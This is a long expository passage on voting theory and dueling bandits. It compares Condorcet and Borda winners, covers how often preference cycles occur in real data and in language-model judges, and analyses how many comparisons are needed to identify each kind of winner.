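In the first matrix, each option beats every option after it in the order A, B, C, D, so there is no cycle of majorities. This property, called weak stochastic transitivity, guarantees a Condorcet winner when there are no ties. *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits* (2026) explains that the strong version adds requirements about the size of the wins. Those requirements ensure that the Borda rule also picks the Condorcet winner. The weak version is not enough, since A is the Condorcet winner in the first matrix but B is the Borda winner.

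Moderate stochastic transitivity, an intermediate condition, doesn't guarantee that the rules agree either. It requires that if i beats j and j beats k, then i beats k at least as strongly as the weaker of those two wins. The first matrix satisfies this for every set of three options, and the rules still disagree.

The same disagreement can arise with only three options. *ANACONDA* (Kleine Buening and Saha, 2022), a paper on learning from preferences that change over time, gives an example in which option 1 beats options 2 and 3 with probability 0.55 each, and option 2 always beats option 3. Option 1 is the Condorcet winner with a Borda score of 0.55, but option 2 is the Borda winner with a score of 0.725. The preference between options 2 and 3 then reverses in every round, so the Borda winner alternates between them while the Condorcet winner stays the same.

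*Connecting Arrow's Theorem, voting theory, and the traveling salesperson problem* (2022) traces disagreements between the rules to a cyclic component in the margins. Any matrix of margins can be split into two parts. In the first part, each option has a score equal to the sum of its margins divided by the number of options, and each margin is the difference between two options' scores. The second part is the remainder, which is cyclic. Each of its rows sums to zero, so it doesn't affect the Borda scores.

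In the first matrix, the scores are 0.015 for A, 0.145 for B, −0.055 for C and −0.105 for D. On scores alone, B would beat A by 0.130. A actually wins by 0.02, so the cyclic part must add 0.150 in A's favour, and it takes a total of 0.150 away from A across the contests with C and D. Without the cyclic part, the matrix looks like this.

| First matrix without its cyclic part | vs A | vs B | vs C | vs D | Average |
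|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | – | 0.37 | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.520 |
| B | 0.63 | – | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.693 |
| C | 0.43 | 0.30 | – | 0.55 | 0.427 |
| D | 0.38 | 0.25 | 0.45 | – | 0.360 |

Every average is unchanged, but B now wins every contest. The algebra does not settle whether the cyclic part is a distortion or a set of real votes, which is the same dispute as the one over Saari's cancelling groups.

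### Single-peaked preferences

In many elections the options lie along a line, such as low, medium and high spending. Preferences are single-peaked if each voter has a favourite point on the line and likes options less the further they are from it in either direction. Voters may have different favourites and may compare options on opposite sides of their favourite in any way.

Preferences are single-peaked if the options can be placed on a line so that each voter likes them less the further they lie to either side of that voter's favourite. Duncan Black showed in the 1940s that such preferences guarantee a Condorcet winner when the number of voters is odd. If the voters are ordered by their favourites, the winner is the middle voter's favourite. Against any rival to its right, this option gets the votes of the middle voter and everyone further left, who together form a majority. The same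 argument applies to rivals on its left. With an even number of voters, the result still holds if the two middle voters share a favourite.

The argument establishes which option wins each contest but not by how much, so it cannot guarantee agreement with Borda. Kleine Buening and Saha's matrix can come from a single-peaked electorate. Suppose 55 of 100 voters rank low spending first, medium second and high third, while the other 45 rank medium first, high second and low third. Low spending is the Condorcet winner, with 55% against each rival. Medium spending is the Borda winner because everyone ranks it first or second.

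More options widen the gap. Suppose there are ten spending levels, and 55 of 100 voters rank them from lowest to highest. The other 45 use the same order, except that they put the lowest level last. The lowest level still wins every contest, but its Borda score of 0.55 puts it fifth.

Mahajne, Nitzan and Volij show that Borda, like every rule that awards points for places, picks the Condorcet winner if there is a strong enough consensus among voters around one particular ranking. This condition restricts how the whole electorate is distributed around that ranking, whereas single-peakedness only limits which rankings voters may hold.

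### How far apart the winners can be

A Condorcet winner never comes last under the Borda rule, because its Borda score is always above the average of 1/2. It also finishes ahead of any Condorcet loser, whose score is always below 1/2. Peter Fishburn and William Gehrlein proved in 1976 that every other rule that awards points by rank can elect a Condorcet loser.

The Condorcet winner can come second to last in the Borda ranking. For example, suppose one of ten options, W, beats each of the others 51% of the time. Eight of the others tie among themselves and always beat the tenth option, L.

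| Option | Sum of results | Borda score |
|---|---|---|
| W | 9 × 0.51 = 4.59 | 0.510 |
| Each of the eight | 0.49 + 7 × 0.50 + 1.00 = 4.99 | 0.554 |
| L | 9 × 0.49 − 8 × 0.49 = 0.49 | 0.054 |

W beats every other option head-to-head but finishes ninth by Borda score. This can happen even when every voter's preferences are consistent. Suppose that 51 of 100 voters put W first and 49 put it last. All 100 rank L below the other eight options, and half rank those eight in one order while the other half use the reverse order.

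How large can the difference in scores be? An option that loses to the Condorcet winner gets less than 1/2 in that contest and at most 1 in each of the other n − 2. Its Borda score can therefore exceed the Condorcet winner's by at most

(n − 2) / (2(n − 1)),

and it never quite reaches that limit. The formula gives zero for two options, 0.333 for four and 0.444 for ten. In the first matrix, the actual difference is 0.173. Jamieson and colleagues' T-shirt example, with scores of 0.94 and 0.51, comes close to the limit for ten designs.

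Without the matrix, we can still use the Borda scores to rule out any option with a score of 1/2 or less as the Condorcet winner. According to *Recursive Borda Aggregation* (2026), we can't rule out any others, because every option with a score above 1/2 is the Condorcet winner in some electorate with the same Borda scores. For example, the two versions of the first matrix have identical Borda scores, but A is the Condorcet winner in the original and B is the Condorcet winner once the cyclic part is removed. Neither C nor D could be the Condorcet winner with those scores.

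This result also explains the cutoff in Nanson's rule, which repeatedly deletes the options with Borda scores of 1/2 or less. A rule that sometimes deleted an option with a score above 1/2 would sometimes delete a Condorcet winner. In the ten-option example, deleting the lower half of the field in the first round would remove W.

### Large majorities and entries of 0 or 1

The disagreements so far all involve a Condorcet winner with narrow wins. If its wins are wide enough, the Borda rule must pick it. *The Borda rule, Condorcet consistency and Condorcet stability* (Baharad and Nitzan, 2003) puts the threshold at (n − 1)/n for n options. An option that beats every rival with more than this share is the Borda winner, whatever the results of the other contests.

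To see why, suppose A gets more than (n − 1)/n against everyone, so its average is also above (n − 1)/n. A rival gets less than 1/n against A and at most 1 in each of its other n − 2 contests. Its average is therefore below

(1/n + n − 2) / (n − 1) = (n − 1)/n,

so A is ahead. The threshold is 1/2 for two options, 0.75 for four and 0.90 for ten. Borda's memoir gave the same figure for the share of first places that guarantees victory. Baharad and Nitzan's condition is easier to meet, because A can beat each rival by the required share with the help of different voters, and need not be the first choice of that many.

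With n options, the threshold cannot be lower than (n − 1)/n. If A gets slightly less than that share of first places, B can win under Borda by coming second on all those ballots and first on the rest, where A comes last. With four options, a Condorcet winner can beat every other option on 74% of ballots, a much larger majority than most elections produce, and still lose under Borda.

The rules also come together when every entry is 0 or 1. An option's row then contains a 1 for each rival it beats and a 0 for each rival it loses to, so the sum of the row is the number of wins:

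Borda(i) = Copeland(i) / (n − 1).

Zoghi and colleagues describe the Borda winner as the option that beats the others by the most and the Copeland winner as the one that beats the most others. If every entry is 0 or 1, all wins are by the same amount, so the two rules agree. They still agree if some entries are 0.50, meaning a draw, as long as the Copeland score counts a draw as half a win.

Entries like these can come from a chess tournament in which each pair plays once, or from one judge who always answers the same question the same way. They also matter for some methods of training language models. A group of voters with consistent rankings produces them only if everybody agrees, and then there is no cycle. A single judge's answers can still form a cycle, and so can the results of games. If there is no Condorcet winner and there are no draws, every option has a worst result of 0, so they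 all tie under the maximin rule and it is of little use.

If there are no ties, rounding each entry of a matrix to the nearest whole number leaves only 0s and 1s. Applying the Borda rule to the rounded matrix is the same as using the Copeland rule. In the first matrix, rounding raises A's score from 0.52 to 1.00 and lowers B's from 0.693 to 0.667.

### When one option is truly best

Condorcet also considered votes that express judgements rather than preferences, where the question has a right answer, such as which of several decisions would be best for society. He argued that if voters sometimes make mistakes, an option that beats every other by a majority is the most likely to be the best one. Young (1988), in *Condorcet's Theory of Voting*, shows that this is not strictly true, because the Borda rule sometimes gives a better estimate of the best option. But Condorcet's method for finding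 the most likely *ranking* is correct.

The difference between these two tasks is easiest to see in a simple model of error. Suppose there is one true ranking, and we have no reason beforehand to think any ranking more likely than another. Each voter judges each pair correctly with the same probability p, which is above 1/2, and all mistakes are independent. Let r = p / (1 − p), the odds that a judgement is correct. The probability of a given ranking, once we have seen the votes, is then proportional to

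r^(the number of votes that agree with the ranking).

The most likely ranking is the one that agrees with the most votes, whatever the value of p. This is Kemeny's ranking, which always puts a Condorcet winner first. But the most likely *best option* is the one with the highest total probability over all the rankings that start with it, and it can differ from the option at the top of Kemeny's ranking.

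In the first matrix, 100 voters make 600 pairwise judgements. The ranking ABCD matches 376 of them, more than any other ranking. Among rankings that start with B, BACD matches the most, with 372. Which option is most likely to be best depends on how reliable the voters are.

- If p is well above 1/2, r is large and a difference of four votes matters a lot. The best ranking outweighs all the others, and A is the most likely to be best.
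- If p is close to 1/2, r is close to 1 and all 24 rankings have similar probabilities. The average agreement over the six rankings that start with each option then decides. For A this average is 306 votes and for B it is 358. The difference of 52 is exactly B's lead in Borda points, so the Borda winner is the most likely to be best.

For 100 voters, A becomes more likely than B to be the best option when p, the probability that each judgement is correct, passes about 0.538. At p = 0.51, B is the best option with probability 0.63 and A with probability 0.31. At p = 0.60, the probabilities are 0.20 for B and 0.80 for A.

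The size of the electorate matters too. With 1,000 voters in the same proportions, the switch comes at p = 0.504, so the Borda winner is the better guess only if voters do barely better than chance. With 25 voters, it comes at 0.648. The votes give some idea of p, since 376 of the 600 judgements, or 63%, agree with the best-fitting ranking. At that reliability, A is the better guess for 100 voters, with a probability of 0.87. For 25 voters, B is slightly better, at 0.54 against 0.46. The case for Borda in this model is therefore strongest when there are few voters and the question is hard.

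The model's weakest assumption is that every pair is equally hard to judge. In the first matrix, voters split 52 to 48 on A against C but 80 to 20 on B against C, which would be strange if they were equally reliable on both pairs. People usually make more mistakes when two options are close in quality. The size of B's wins over C and D would then be evidence of how good B is, but the model can't use it that way.

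## How often the rules disagree in practice

The Borda rule can pick a different option even when there is a Condorcet winner, and when there isn't one, all the rules can disagree. How often the rules disagree depends heavily on where the preference matrix comes from.

### Rankings drawn at random

The simplest way to estimate how often a Condorcet winner exists is to assume that each voter independently draws a ranking at random, with every ranking equally likely. Voting theorists call this model the impartial culture. With three voters and three options, there are 216 possible sets of ballots. Twelve of them produce a cycle, so a Condorcet winner exists 94.4% of the time.

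With three options, the chance that a Condorcet winner exists approaches 91.2% as the number of voters grows. Caizergues, Durand and colleagues (2025) show in *Probability of a Condorcet Winner for Large Electorates* that the gap from this limit shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of voters, and that its size depends on whether that number is odd or even. Even numbers allow exact ties. For example, two voters have a strict Condorcet winner only if they agree on first place, which happens a third of the time.

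Adding options matters much more than adding voters. With seven options and a large electorate, the chance is about 63%, according to a result that Brandl and colleagues cite. Sauermann (2022), in *On the probability of a Condorcet winner*, found how fast it falls when the number of voters is fixed and the number of options, n, keeps growing. With 2k − 1 voters, it is approximately

C × n^(−(k−1)/k),

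where C depends only on k. For three voters, k is 2 and C is about 2.78, so the chance falls with the square root of n. It is roughly one in four with 100 options and just under 3% with 10,000. With five voters the exponent is −2/3 instead of −1/2, so the fall is steeper.

Sauermann proves that Condorcet winners can be rarer than they are when all rankings are equally likely, which some writers had assumed was the worst case. In the actual worst case, the options are arranged in a circle, and each voter starts at a random point and ranks them in order around it. With three voters and 100 options, there is then a Condorcet winner only 3% of the time. Condorcet winners are this rare even though the contests between neighbours are one-sided, as each option beats the next with probability 0.99.

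Neither model represents real preferences well. As the number of voters grows, the observed matrix approaches the matrix of the population they come from. If that population has a Condorcet winner, a large enough electorate will almost certainly have the same one. The impartial culture is a special case because every entry in its population matrix is exactly 0.50, so chance decides every contest, however many people vote.

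The Mallows model assumes that voters lean towards one reference ranking. Any other ranking is less likely by a constant factor for each swap of neighbouring options needed to turn the reference ranking into it. Caizergues and colleagues note that the reference ranking's top option is then the Condorcet winner with a probability that approaches 1 as the electorate grows, and this holds even if the leaning is slight. This result is too optimistic for a divided population, because the model treats everyone's ranking as a noisy copy of the same one.

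Spatial models fall between these extremes. They place voters and options at points in a space, and voters prefer closer options. Brandl and colleagues cite simulations with 15 voters in which a Condorcet winner existed 98% of the time with three options and 59% of the time with 50.

### Charts, races and city indicators

In *Collecting, Classifying, Analyzing, and Using Real-World Elections*, Boehmer and Schaar (2023) assembled 7,582 elections from real rankings. Few are elections in the usual sense. A "voter" might be one week of the tennis world rankings, one lap of a Formula 1 race, one country's Spotify chart or one measure of the quality of life in cities. To make the data comparable, they drew 500 small elections from each of twelve datasets, each election with 15 options and 30 voters.

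Of these elections, 86% had a strict Condorcet winner. Another 8% had only a weak one, which ties at least one contest but loses none. The weak winners are partly a result of using 30 voters, since an odd number would have ruled out ties. In datasets with very similar rankings, such as weekly sports rankings, about 96% of elections had a strict winner, compared with only 37% in the city data.

When there was a strict Condorcet winner, the Borda rule picked it 88% of the time. In about 10% of all the elections, then, there was a strict Condorcet winner that Borda did not pick. Boehmer and Schaar did not test the maximin rule, but it always picks a strict Condorcet winner, so it would have disagreed with Borda in each of those cases. Plurality voting, which counts only first places, also picked the Condorcet winner 88% of the time, which is surprising because Borda uses much more of each ballot.

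Borda did worst on the two Formula 1 datasets, at 77%, although the other rules did much better there. A plausible reason is that a leading driver can have a few terrible laps or races. Coming last among 15 drivers earns 14 fewer Borda points than coming first, but a driver with a few last places can still finish ahead of each rival in most laps or races.

The rules agreed much less often in elections without a Condorcet winner. The share of elections in which Borda and Copeland picked the same option was at least 27 percentage points lower than in the full set. Some of this drop may come from ties, which are common under Copeland when there is a cycle. The researchers broke ties using a fixed order of the candidates.

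The overall figure of 86% is an average over a particular mix of datasets, each given equal weight, so it doesn't estimate the chance that a typical election has a Condorcet winner. The city figure has an especially narrow basis, because all 500 city elections come from one table of twelve indicators, which can rank the same city very differently.

### National elections

Cycles are much rarer when people judge political parties. In *On the prevalence of Condorcet's paradox*, Barbaro and Kurella (2025) studied 212 parliamentary and 41 presidential elections in 59 countries. They used post-election surveys in which 424,413 people rated up to nine parties or candidates on an 11-point scale. They turned each person's ratings into a ranking, with equal ratings as ties and unrated parties last.

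They found one election in which a cycle left no Condorcet winner, the Peruvian presidential election of 2011. This cycle disappeared when they weighted the respondents to correct for groups under-represented in the survey. Four other elections had a cycle below the Condorcet winner. Across all the elections, only 5 of 8,099 sets of three parties or candidates formed a cycle.

To check whether sampling error might be hiding more cycles, Barbaro and Kurella redrew each survey's respondents 10,000 times, with replacement. In 198 of the 212 parliamentary elections, none of the redrawn samples had a cycle, even though some of the contests were very close.

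The Dutch election of 2017 shows why close contests are not enough to produce a cycle. Among 938 respondents, the centrist party D66 was the Condorcet winner. It beat the conservative VVD by 342 to 327, and the VVD beat the left-wing GroenLinks by 376 to 368. Reversing both results would create a cycle, since D66 would still beat GroenLinks. But the only strict ranking that helps to reverse both is GroenLinks first, the VVD second and D66 last. Just 50 respondents held it, since few people put the party in the middle below the parties on both sides. A sample with more VVD supporters, for example, might reverse the party's defeat by D66, but would increase its lead over GroenLinks.

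Majority preferences can avoid a cycle even when some voters' preferences are not single-peaked. About 80% of respondents had single-peaked preferences over the three Dutch parties, and the remaining 20% did not form a large enough bloc to create a cycle.

Results from other studies are less uniform. Earlier research found likely cycles in Denmark in 1994 and the United States in 2016. Barbaro and Kurella also cite Desai and Kalandrakis, who studied 196 parliamentary elections and found that the vast majority had no strict Condorcet winner, though all had at least one weak winner. The surveys may also miss cycles among parties or candidates they did not include. Still, no study that Barbaro and Kurella cite suggests that cycles among major parties are common.

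Most Borda winners (93.4%) were also Condorcet winners. The two matched 98% of the time when the Condorcet winner was a social democratic, socialist or liberal party, and 85% of the time when it was conservative or Christian democratic.

For voters, the choice between Borda and Condorcet matters less than whether to replace the existing system with either. Under proportional representation, the Condorcet winner was the largest party in only 61% of elections. In the 2017 Dutch election, D66 won every pairwise contest but only 12% of the actual vote. In Mexico's 2000 presidential election, Vicente Fox won the most votes although he was the Condorcet loser in the survey data.

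### Search algorithms

The rules disagree much more in the data on web-search algorithms that Zoghi and colleagues used to test their learning methods. They compared 136 simple algorithms for ranking web pages, each based on one feature, such as a page's PageRank score. For each pair, they merged the two lists of results and checked which list's pages got more clicks. They estimated each entry of the matrix from 400,000 such comparisons, then drew smaller sets of algorithms from it.

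The Borda winner was also a Copeland winner in only 51% of the resulting matrices. It had a positive probability under the von Neumann lottery in 78%, but this test is easier to pass because the lottery can include several options and any positive probability counted as a match. In at least 26% of the matrices, the Borda winner was in the lottery but was not a Copeland winner.

These figures are not directly comparable with the 88% for sports and charts, because that figure covers only elections with a Condorcet winner and many of the search matrices had none.

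The clicks were also simulated. Experts had labelled which pages were relevant to each query, and a model of user behaviour turned the labels into clicks. Zoghi and colleagues chose a model in which users want to learn about several sides of a topic and often keep reading after they find a good page. Under two other standard models of clicking, including one in which users look for a single page, the full set of 136 algorithms did have a Condorcet winner. Whether the same algorithms and expert labels produce a Condorcet winner can therefore depend on how people use the results.

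### Language models as judges

Developers often use one language model to compare another's responses because this is cheaper than paying people. *Voting with the Graph* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) measured how often such judges contradict themselves. For each prompt, a judge compared four responses in all six possible pairs and could call a tie. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 produced a cycle on 5.0% of prompts and DeepSeek-V3.2 on 8.2%. Rates across the judges tested ranged from 5% to 9%.

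A judge that tossed a fair coin for each pair would produce a cycle on 62.5% of prompts, so these judges are far from random. But a little noise is enough to explain the cycles. If a judge has one true ranking of the four responses and departs from it at random, with the same probability on every pair, an error rate of 2–3% produces cycles on 5–8% of prompts.

Liu, Zhang and colleagues argue that the cycles are mostly noise of this kind. Their mathematical argument is that if the responses have a true ranking and errors are independent, a comparison that appears in many cycles is more likely to be a mistake. But these assumptions rule out any other explanation for a cycle, so the argument can't show that cycles are errors, though it can help to find errors.

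Judges can also produce cycles without randomness. Suppose a judge prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three criteria, such as accuracy, clarity and brevity. If the rankings of three responses on these criteria match the rankings of the three groups of voters in the classic cycle, the judge's choices will form a cycle every time.

The experiments offer only weak support for the noise explanation. The researchers deleted comparisons that conflicted with an overall ranking and trained a model on the rest. It scored 52.9% on Arena-Hard, a benchmark of difficult prompts, against 51.6% for a model trained on the unfiltered win rates. Each score varied by about one point between training runs. Deleting comparisons might also help even if the cycles were real, because a consistent ranking is easier to learn from.

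A better test would be to ask the judge each question many times and take the majority answer. This should remove most cycles caused by random errors but leave those caused by conflicting criteria.

With one set of instructions, the judge model Qwen3-32B agreed with the benchmark's labels 85.7% of the time, excluding ties, and produced cycles on 6.7% of prompts. If its errors were independent and equally likely on every pair, more than a quarter of prompts would have a cycle. The lower observed rate suggests that most of its errors follow some pattern, such as a steady preference for longer responses, or are concentrated on pairs that are hard to judge.

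A low cycle rate does not make a judge reliable, because a judge that always preferred the longer response would never produce a cycle. Ties also lower the rate. When different instructions led Qwen3-32B to call more ties, its cycle rate fell to 2.3% and its accuracy fell to 76.8%.

### Are cycles inevitable among many responses?

Cycles are uncommon with four responses. But a language model can write an enormous number of responses to the same prompt, and Liu, Long and colleagues (2025) prove in *Statistical Impossibility and Possibility of Aligning LLMs with Human Preferences* that cycles become almost certain as the number of responses grows.

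Their theorem concerns a panel of at least three people, each of whom ranks all n responses. Each response has a positive weight. A person draws a first choice with probability proportional to the weights, then a second choice from the remaining responses in the same way, and so on. This is called the Luce model. If all the weights lie between two fixed positive bounds, then

the probability of at least one cycle ≥ 1 − c₁ × e^(−c₂n),

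where c₁ and c₂ are positive constants that don't depend on n.

The case of three people with equal weights shows why. If we divide the responses into separate groups of three, each group has a 1 in 18 chance of forming a cycle, independently of the others. With 99 responses there are 33 groups, so the chance that none of them forms a cycle is (17/18)^33, or about 15%. With 300 responses it is 0.3%. The chance of having no cycles at all is even lower, because cycles can also form across groups. Unequal weights change the 1 in 18, but as long as the weights are bounded, the chance for each group cannot approach zero.

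A Condorcet winner can exist even when other responses form a cycle, because it may beat everything in the cycle. Liu, Long and colleagues therefore prove separately that, for a fixed panel, the chance of a Condorcet winner also approaches zero as n grows. The rate is the same as Sauermann found for equally likely rankings, apart from logarithmic factors. This holds even if one response has a much larger weight than the others, because with enough rivals, some will beat it by luck on a majority of the panel's rankings.

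They conclude from the first result that a reward model, which gives each response a single score, cannot fully capture human preferences. They are right that no set of scores can match every majority preference if those preferences form a cycle, but the theorem's assumptions make the conclusion weaker than it sounds.

The most important assumption is that the panel stays the same size while the number of responses grows, because the cycles in Liu, Long and colleagues' theorem come from asking too few people. Under the Luce model, each person's choice between any two responses follows the Bradley-Terry model, with the weights as strengths. The population that the panel comes from therefore has no cycles, and a reward model with one score per response describes its matrix perfectly. Liu, Long and colleagues also prove that a Bradley-Terry population without ties always has a Condorcet winner.

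Panel size makes a large difference. Suppose 55% of a population prefers one response to another. A random panel of three will have the wrong majority about 43% of the time, compared with less than 0.1% for a panel of 1,000. For any fixed set of responses with different weights, a large enough panel will almost certainly have no cycles.

The bounds on the weights also matter, because as more responses share the same limited range, many must have nearly equal weights, and ranking them correctly takes ever larger panels. Cycles among such responses are likely but do little harm, since people would be almost equally happy with any of them. The bounds also prevent new responses from becoming ever worse. If most new responses were nonsense, they would have little chance of beating the good ones, and adding more of them need not eliminate the Condorcet winner.

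The theorem also assumes that everyone draws from the same weights, although the result about winners still holds if a minority of the panel ranks the responses in any way. Real populations contain groups with different tastes, and mixing them can create cycles that a larger panel will not remove. Mixing them can also prevent cycles, as the left–right divide seems to do in national elections. Researchers would need many people's judgements of the same pairs to find out which happens with chatbot responses.

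## Finding each winner from noisy comparisons

Collecting judgements takes time and money, so estimating every entry of the matrix equally well is wasteful if the aim is only to find the best option. An algorithm that chooses each comparison based on earlier results can concentrate on the pairs that matter. The rule for picking the winner determines which pairs matter and how many comparisons they need.

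This is the dueling bandit problem. In an ordinary bandit problem, named after the "one-armed bandit" slot machine, a learner picks one of K options in each round and receives a numerical reward. In a dueling bandit, it picks two options, x and y, and finds out only which won. The merged lists of search results described earlier are one way to run such duels.

### Few duels or low regret

The learner can have either of two goals. The first is to name the winner in as few duels as possible while keeping the probability of error at or below a limit δ, such as 5%. Every duel counts equally, whichever options it compares. This goal suits a company that tests designs on paid volunteers before launching one.

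The other goal matters when real customers see the options while the learning goes on. Every round spent on poor options then has a cost, called regret. For the Condorcet rule, Busa-Fekete and colleagues give the usual definition, which is the average margin by which the Condorcet winner w beats the two chosen options:

Condorcet regret in one round = [P(w,x) + P(w,y) − 1] / 2.

For the Borda rule, Saha, Koren and Mansour (2020), in *Adversarial Dueling Bandits*, use the average shortfall in Borda score from the Borda winner b:

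Borda regret in one round = Borda(b) − [Borda(x) + Borda(y)] / 2.

Total regret is the sum of the regret over all T rounds. The learner may duel an option with itself, which provides no information but adds no regret if that option is the winner. In the first matrix, the behaviour that minimises regret is quite different under the two definitions.

| Duel in the first matrix | Condorcet regret | Borda regret |
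|---|---|---|
| A against A | 0 | 0.173 |
| A against B | 0.010 | 0.087 |
| B against B | 0.020 | 0 |
| B against D | 0.020 | 0.167 |
| C against D | 0.020 | 0.300 |

For every 1,000 rounds, a learner that settles on A accumulates 173 units of Borda regret, and one that settles on B accumulates 20 units of Condorcet regret. Some researchers count only the regret of the better option in each duel, which makes sense if the user sees both options and can take either.

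A method for identifying the winner also keeps regret low if T is known in advance. The learner runs the method with δ = 1/T, then duels the option it returns with itself for the remaining rounds. A wrong choice could add up to 1 to the regret in each of up to T rounds, but its probability is at most 1/T, so it adds at most 1 to the expected total.

### The Borda winner as an ordinary bandit problem

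An option's Borda score is its chance of beating a random rival, and a learner can sample that chance directly. Jamieson and colleagues describe the procedure:

1. To test option i, draw a rival uniformly at random from the other options.
2. Duel i against this rival, and record a reward of 1 if i wins and 0 if it loses.
3. The expected reward is exactly Borda(i), so any method that finds the best option in an ordinary bandit problem will find the Borda winner.

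The number of duels this takes is roughly

log(1/δ) × [the sum of 1/gap(i)² over all options i except the winner],

where gap(i) is the winner's lead over i in Borda score. The gaps are squared because sampling error shrinks only with the square root of the number of duels, so halving a gap quadruples the duels.

No method that works on every matrix can do much better. Jamieson and colleagues prove that the average number of comparisons such a method needs is at least log(1/(2δ))/90 times the same sum. Their proof covers matrices with at least four options and all entries between 3/8 and 5/8.

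In the first matrix, B leads A by 0.173, C by 0.267 and D by 0.333. The sum is 33 + 14 + 9 = 56. This figure leaves out constants and logarithms, as do the other duel counts below, so only the ratios between them mean much. (B's entries of 0.80 lie outside the range of the lower bound's proof, but the procedure itself works for any entries.)

A learner can need fewer duels than the sum if it can assume some structure in the preference matrix. Suppose two leading options do equally well against nearly everyone and differ only against one rival. With n options, their Borda scores then differ by order 1/n, so drawing rivals at random takes at least on the order of n² duels. A learner that looks for the rival that separates them needs only about n log n. Jamieson and colleagues built an algorithm on this idea, and it needed as few as half the duels on two sets of web-search data. It named the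 right winner in every trial, although they had first removed one ranking method from the larger dataset because its Borda score was too close to the leader's.

### Confirming a Condorcet winner

The obvious way to confirm that A is the Condorcet winner is to duel it against each rival until every win is beyond reasonable doubt. This takes about

log(1/δ) × [the sum of 1/(P(A,j) − 1/2)² over all rivals j]

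duels. In the first matrix, each of A's margins is 0.02, so each contest needs 1/0.02² = 2,500 and the total is 7,500. That is more than 130 times the Borda figure.

If we know that a Condorcet winner exists, we can also find it indirectly by eliminating the other options, since a single loss rules an option out. C loses to A by only 0.02 but to B by 0.30, so the learner can eliminate C with about 11 duels against B, without settling the close contest between A and C. The same goes for D. B needs the full 2,500 duels because its only loss is the narrow one to A. The total is about 2,520 duels, a third of the number needed by the direct method but still 45 times the number needed to find the Borda winner.

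El Mehdi Saad, Victor Thuot and Nicolas Verzelen analyse this approach in *The Sampling Complexity of Condorcet Winner Identification in Dueling Bandits*. The difficulty is that the learner doesn't know in advance who beats whom heavily. Suppose option i has s losses with a margin of at least m. A random rival inflicts one of these losses with probability of about s/K, so the learner has to try about K/s rivals, with roughly 1/m² duels each. It then has to make sure that the loss it found is real. Each option therefore has two costs:

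- search: K / (s × m²)
- certification: log(1/δ) / m²

To eliminate an option, the learner can look for its heaviest loss, which takes few duels to confirm but may take many to find. If the option has many moderate losses, the learner can look for one of those instead, which is easier to find but takes more duels to confirm. Saad and colleagues add up the duels needed for finding and confirming a loss across all the options that must be eliminated, with an extra factor of log(1/δ) on the largest search term. Up to logarithmic factors, their algorithm needs no more duels than this total or the direct method, whichever is smaller, and it achieves this without being told which one that is. It repeatedly scores the remaining options and drops the lowest-scoring eighth. If it can't certify a winner at the end, it doubles its limit on duels and starts again.

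For the first matrix, this guarantee is no better than the direct one. B has only one loss, by 0.02, so the formula gives 4/0.02² = 10,000 for B's search. With four options, though, the learner hardly needs to search. A hundred duels for each of the six pairs would almost certainly reveal B's wide wins over C and D, and the learner could use its remaining duels to compare A with B.

That last contest is unavoidable. Saad and colleagues show that the average number of duels must be at least about a quarter of the number needed to certify every option's heaviest loss. Their proof requires matrix entries between 0.25 and 0.75. The first matrix goes slightly outside that range, but almost all the duels it requires are for telling 0.52 from 0.50.

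Elimination saves duels by assuming that a Condorcet winner exists. Suppose C's true probability of beating A is 0.52 and the rest of the first matrix is unchanged. Then A beats B, B beats C and C beats A, so there is no Condorcet winner. A learner that eliminated B, C and D by their losses would still name A, because it never checked A against C. The direct method would have found that A loses to C.

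### When the Borda winner is harder to find

Finding the Condorcet winner can sometimes take fewer duels than finding the Borda winner, unlike in the first matrix. Suppose three options have P(A,B) = P(A,C) = 0.60 and P(B,C) = 0.79. A beats both B and C comfortably, so it is the Condorcet winner. It is also the Borda winner, but its score is 0.600 and B's is 0.595. The learner needs about 40,000 duels to detect this gap of 0.005.

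In a larger example with 100 options, A beats each of the other 99 with probability 0.52. Each of those 99 beats 49 of the other 98 with probability 0.80 and loses to the remaining 49 with the same probability. A is again both the Condorcet winner and the Borda winner, and its Borda score is about 0.02 higher than that of every other option.

| Approximate number of duels | Borda | Condorcet, direct | Condorcet, certifying the heaviest losses |
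|---|---|---|---|
| First matrix | 56 | 7,500 | 2,520 |
| Three options, close Borda race | 40,000 | 200 | 110 |
| 100 options | 243,000 | 248,000 | 1,100 |

In the example with 100 options, heavy losses are easy to find because every option except A has 49 of them. Searching adds about 2,300 duels to the 1,100 for certification, so the total is still about 70 times lower than for either alternative. The number of duels needed to name a winner therefore depends on how close the decisive contests are under each rule, and neither rule has a general advantage.

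These formulas predict the savings only roughly. The guarantee of Saad and colleagues omits logarithmic factors, one of them raised to the sixth power, which could cancel the advantage with 100 options. In their simulations on artificial matrices with 64 options, however, their algorithm needed fewer duels than a method designed around the direct bound. A third method, which looks for each option's strongest opponent and then verifies the losses, was competitive at 64 options but needed far more duels as the number of options rose towards 900. All three methods ran with adjusted constants because the theoretical ones are too conservative.

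A learner can also use fewer duels by accepting a near-winner. In the close Borda race, a learner that accepts any option with a Borda score within 0.05 of the best needs hundreds of duels instead of 40,000, and loses very little if it picks B. Under the Condorcet rule, the same tolerance can let it accept a bad option. Busa-Fekete and colleagues mention one definition by which an option is good enough if it loses to the winner by less than the tolerance. In the first matrix, A beats every other option by only 0.02, so with a tolerance of 0.05 even D would be good enough, although it loses every contest.

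### Regret when preferences change

Regret changes the comparison again, because some duels now cost more than others. Under the Condorcet rule, close contests take many duels, but each of those duels is cheap. An option that loses to the winner by a margin m needs about 1/m² duels at a cost of order m each, so it contributes only about 1/m to the total. With fixed preferences, the lowest achievable regret is of the order of

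log T × [the sum of 1/m(i) over all options i except the winner].

In *Versatile Dueling Bandits*, Saha and Gaillard (2022) gave the first algorithm that achieves this for any matrix with a Condorcet winner. For the first matrix, the sum is 3/0.02 = 150, compared with 7,500 for naming the winner directly.

The same reduction isn't possible under the Borda rule. To show this, Saha and colleagues divide the options into a good half and a bad half. Options in the same half tie with one another, and good options beat bad ones with probability 0.90. One good option does slightly better, beating the bad ones with probability 0.90 + ε.

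1. Only duels between good and bad options can reveal which good option is best, since the learner already knows how the other duels turn out on average.
2. Each of these duels costs about 0.2 in Borda regret, because a bad option takes part.
3. Finding the best option takes about K/ε² such duels, so the search costs on the order of K/ε².
4. A learner that gives up the search and settles for another good option loses on the order of ε per round, or εT in total.

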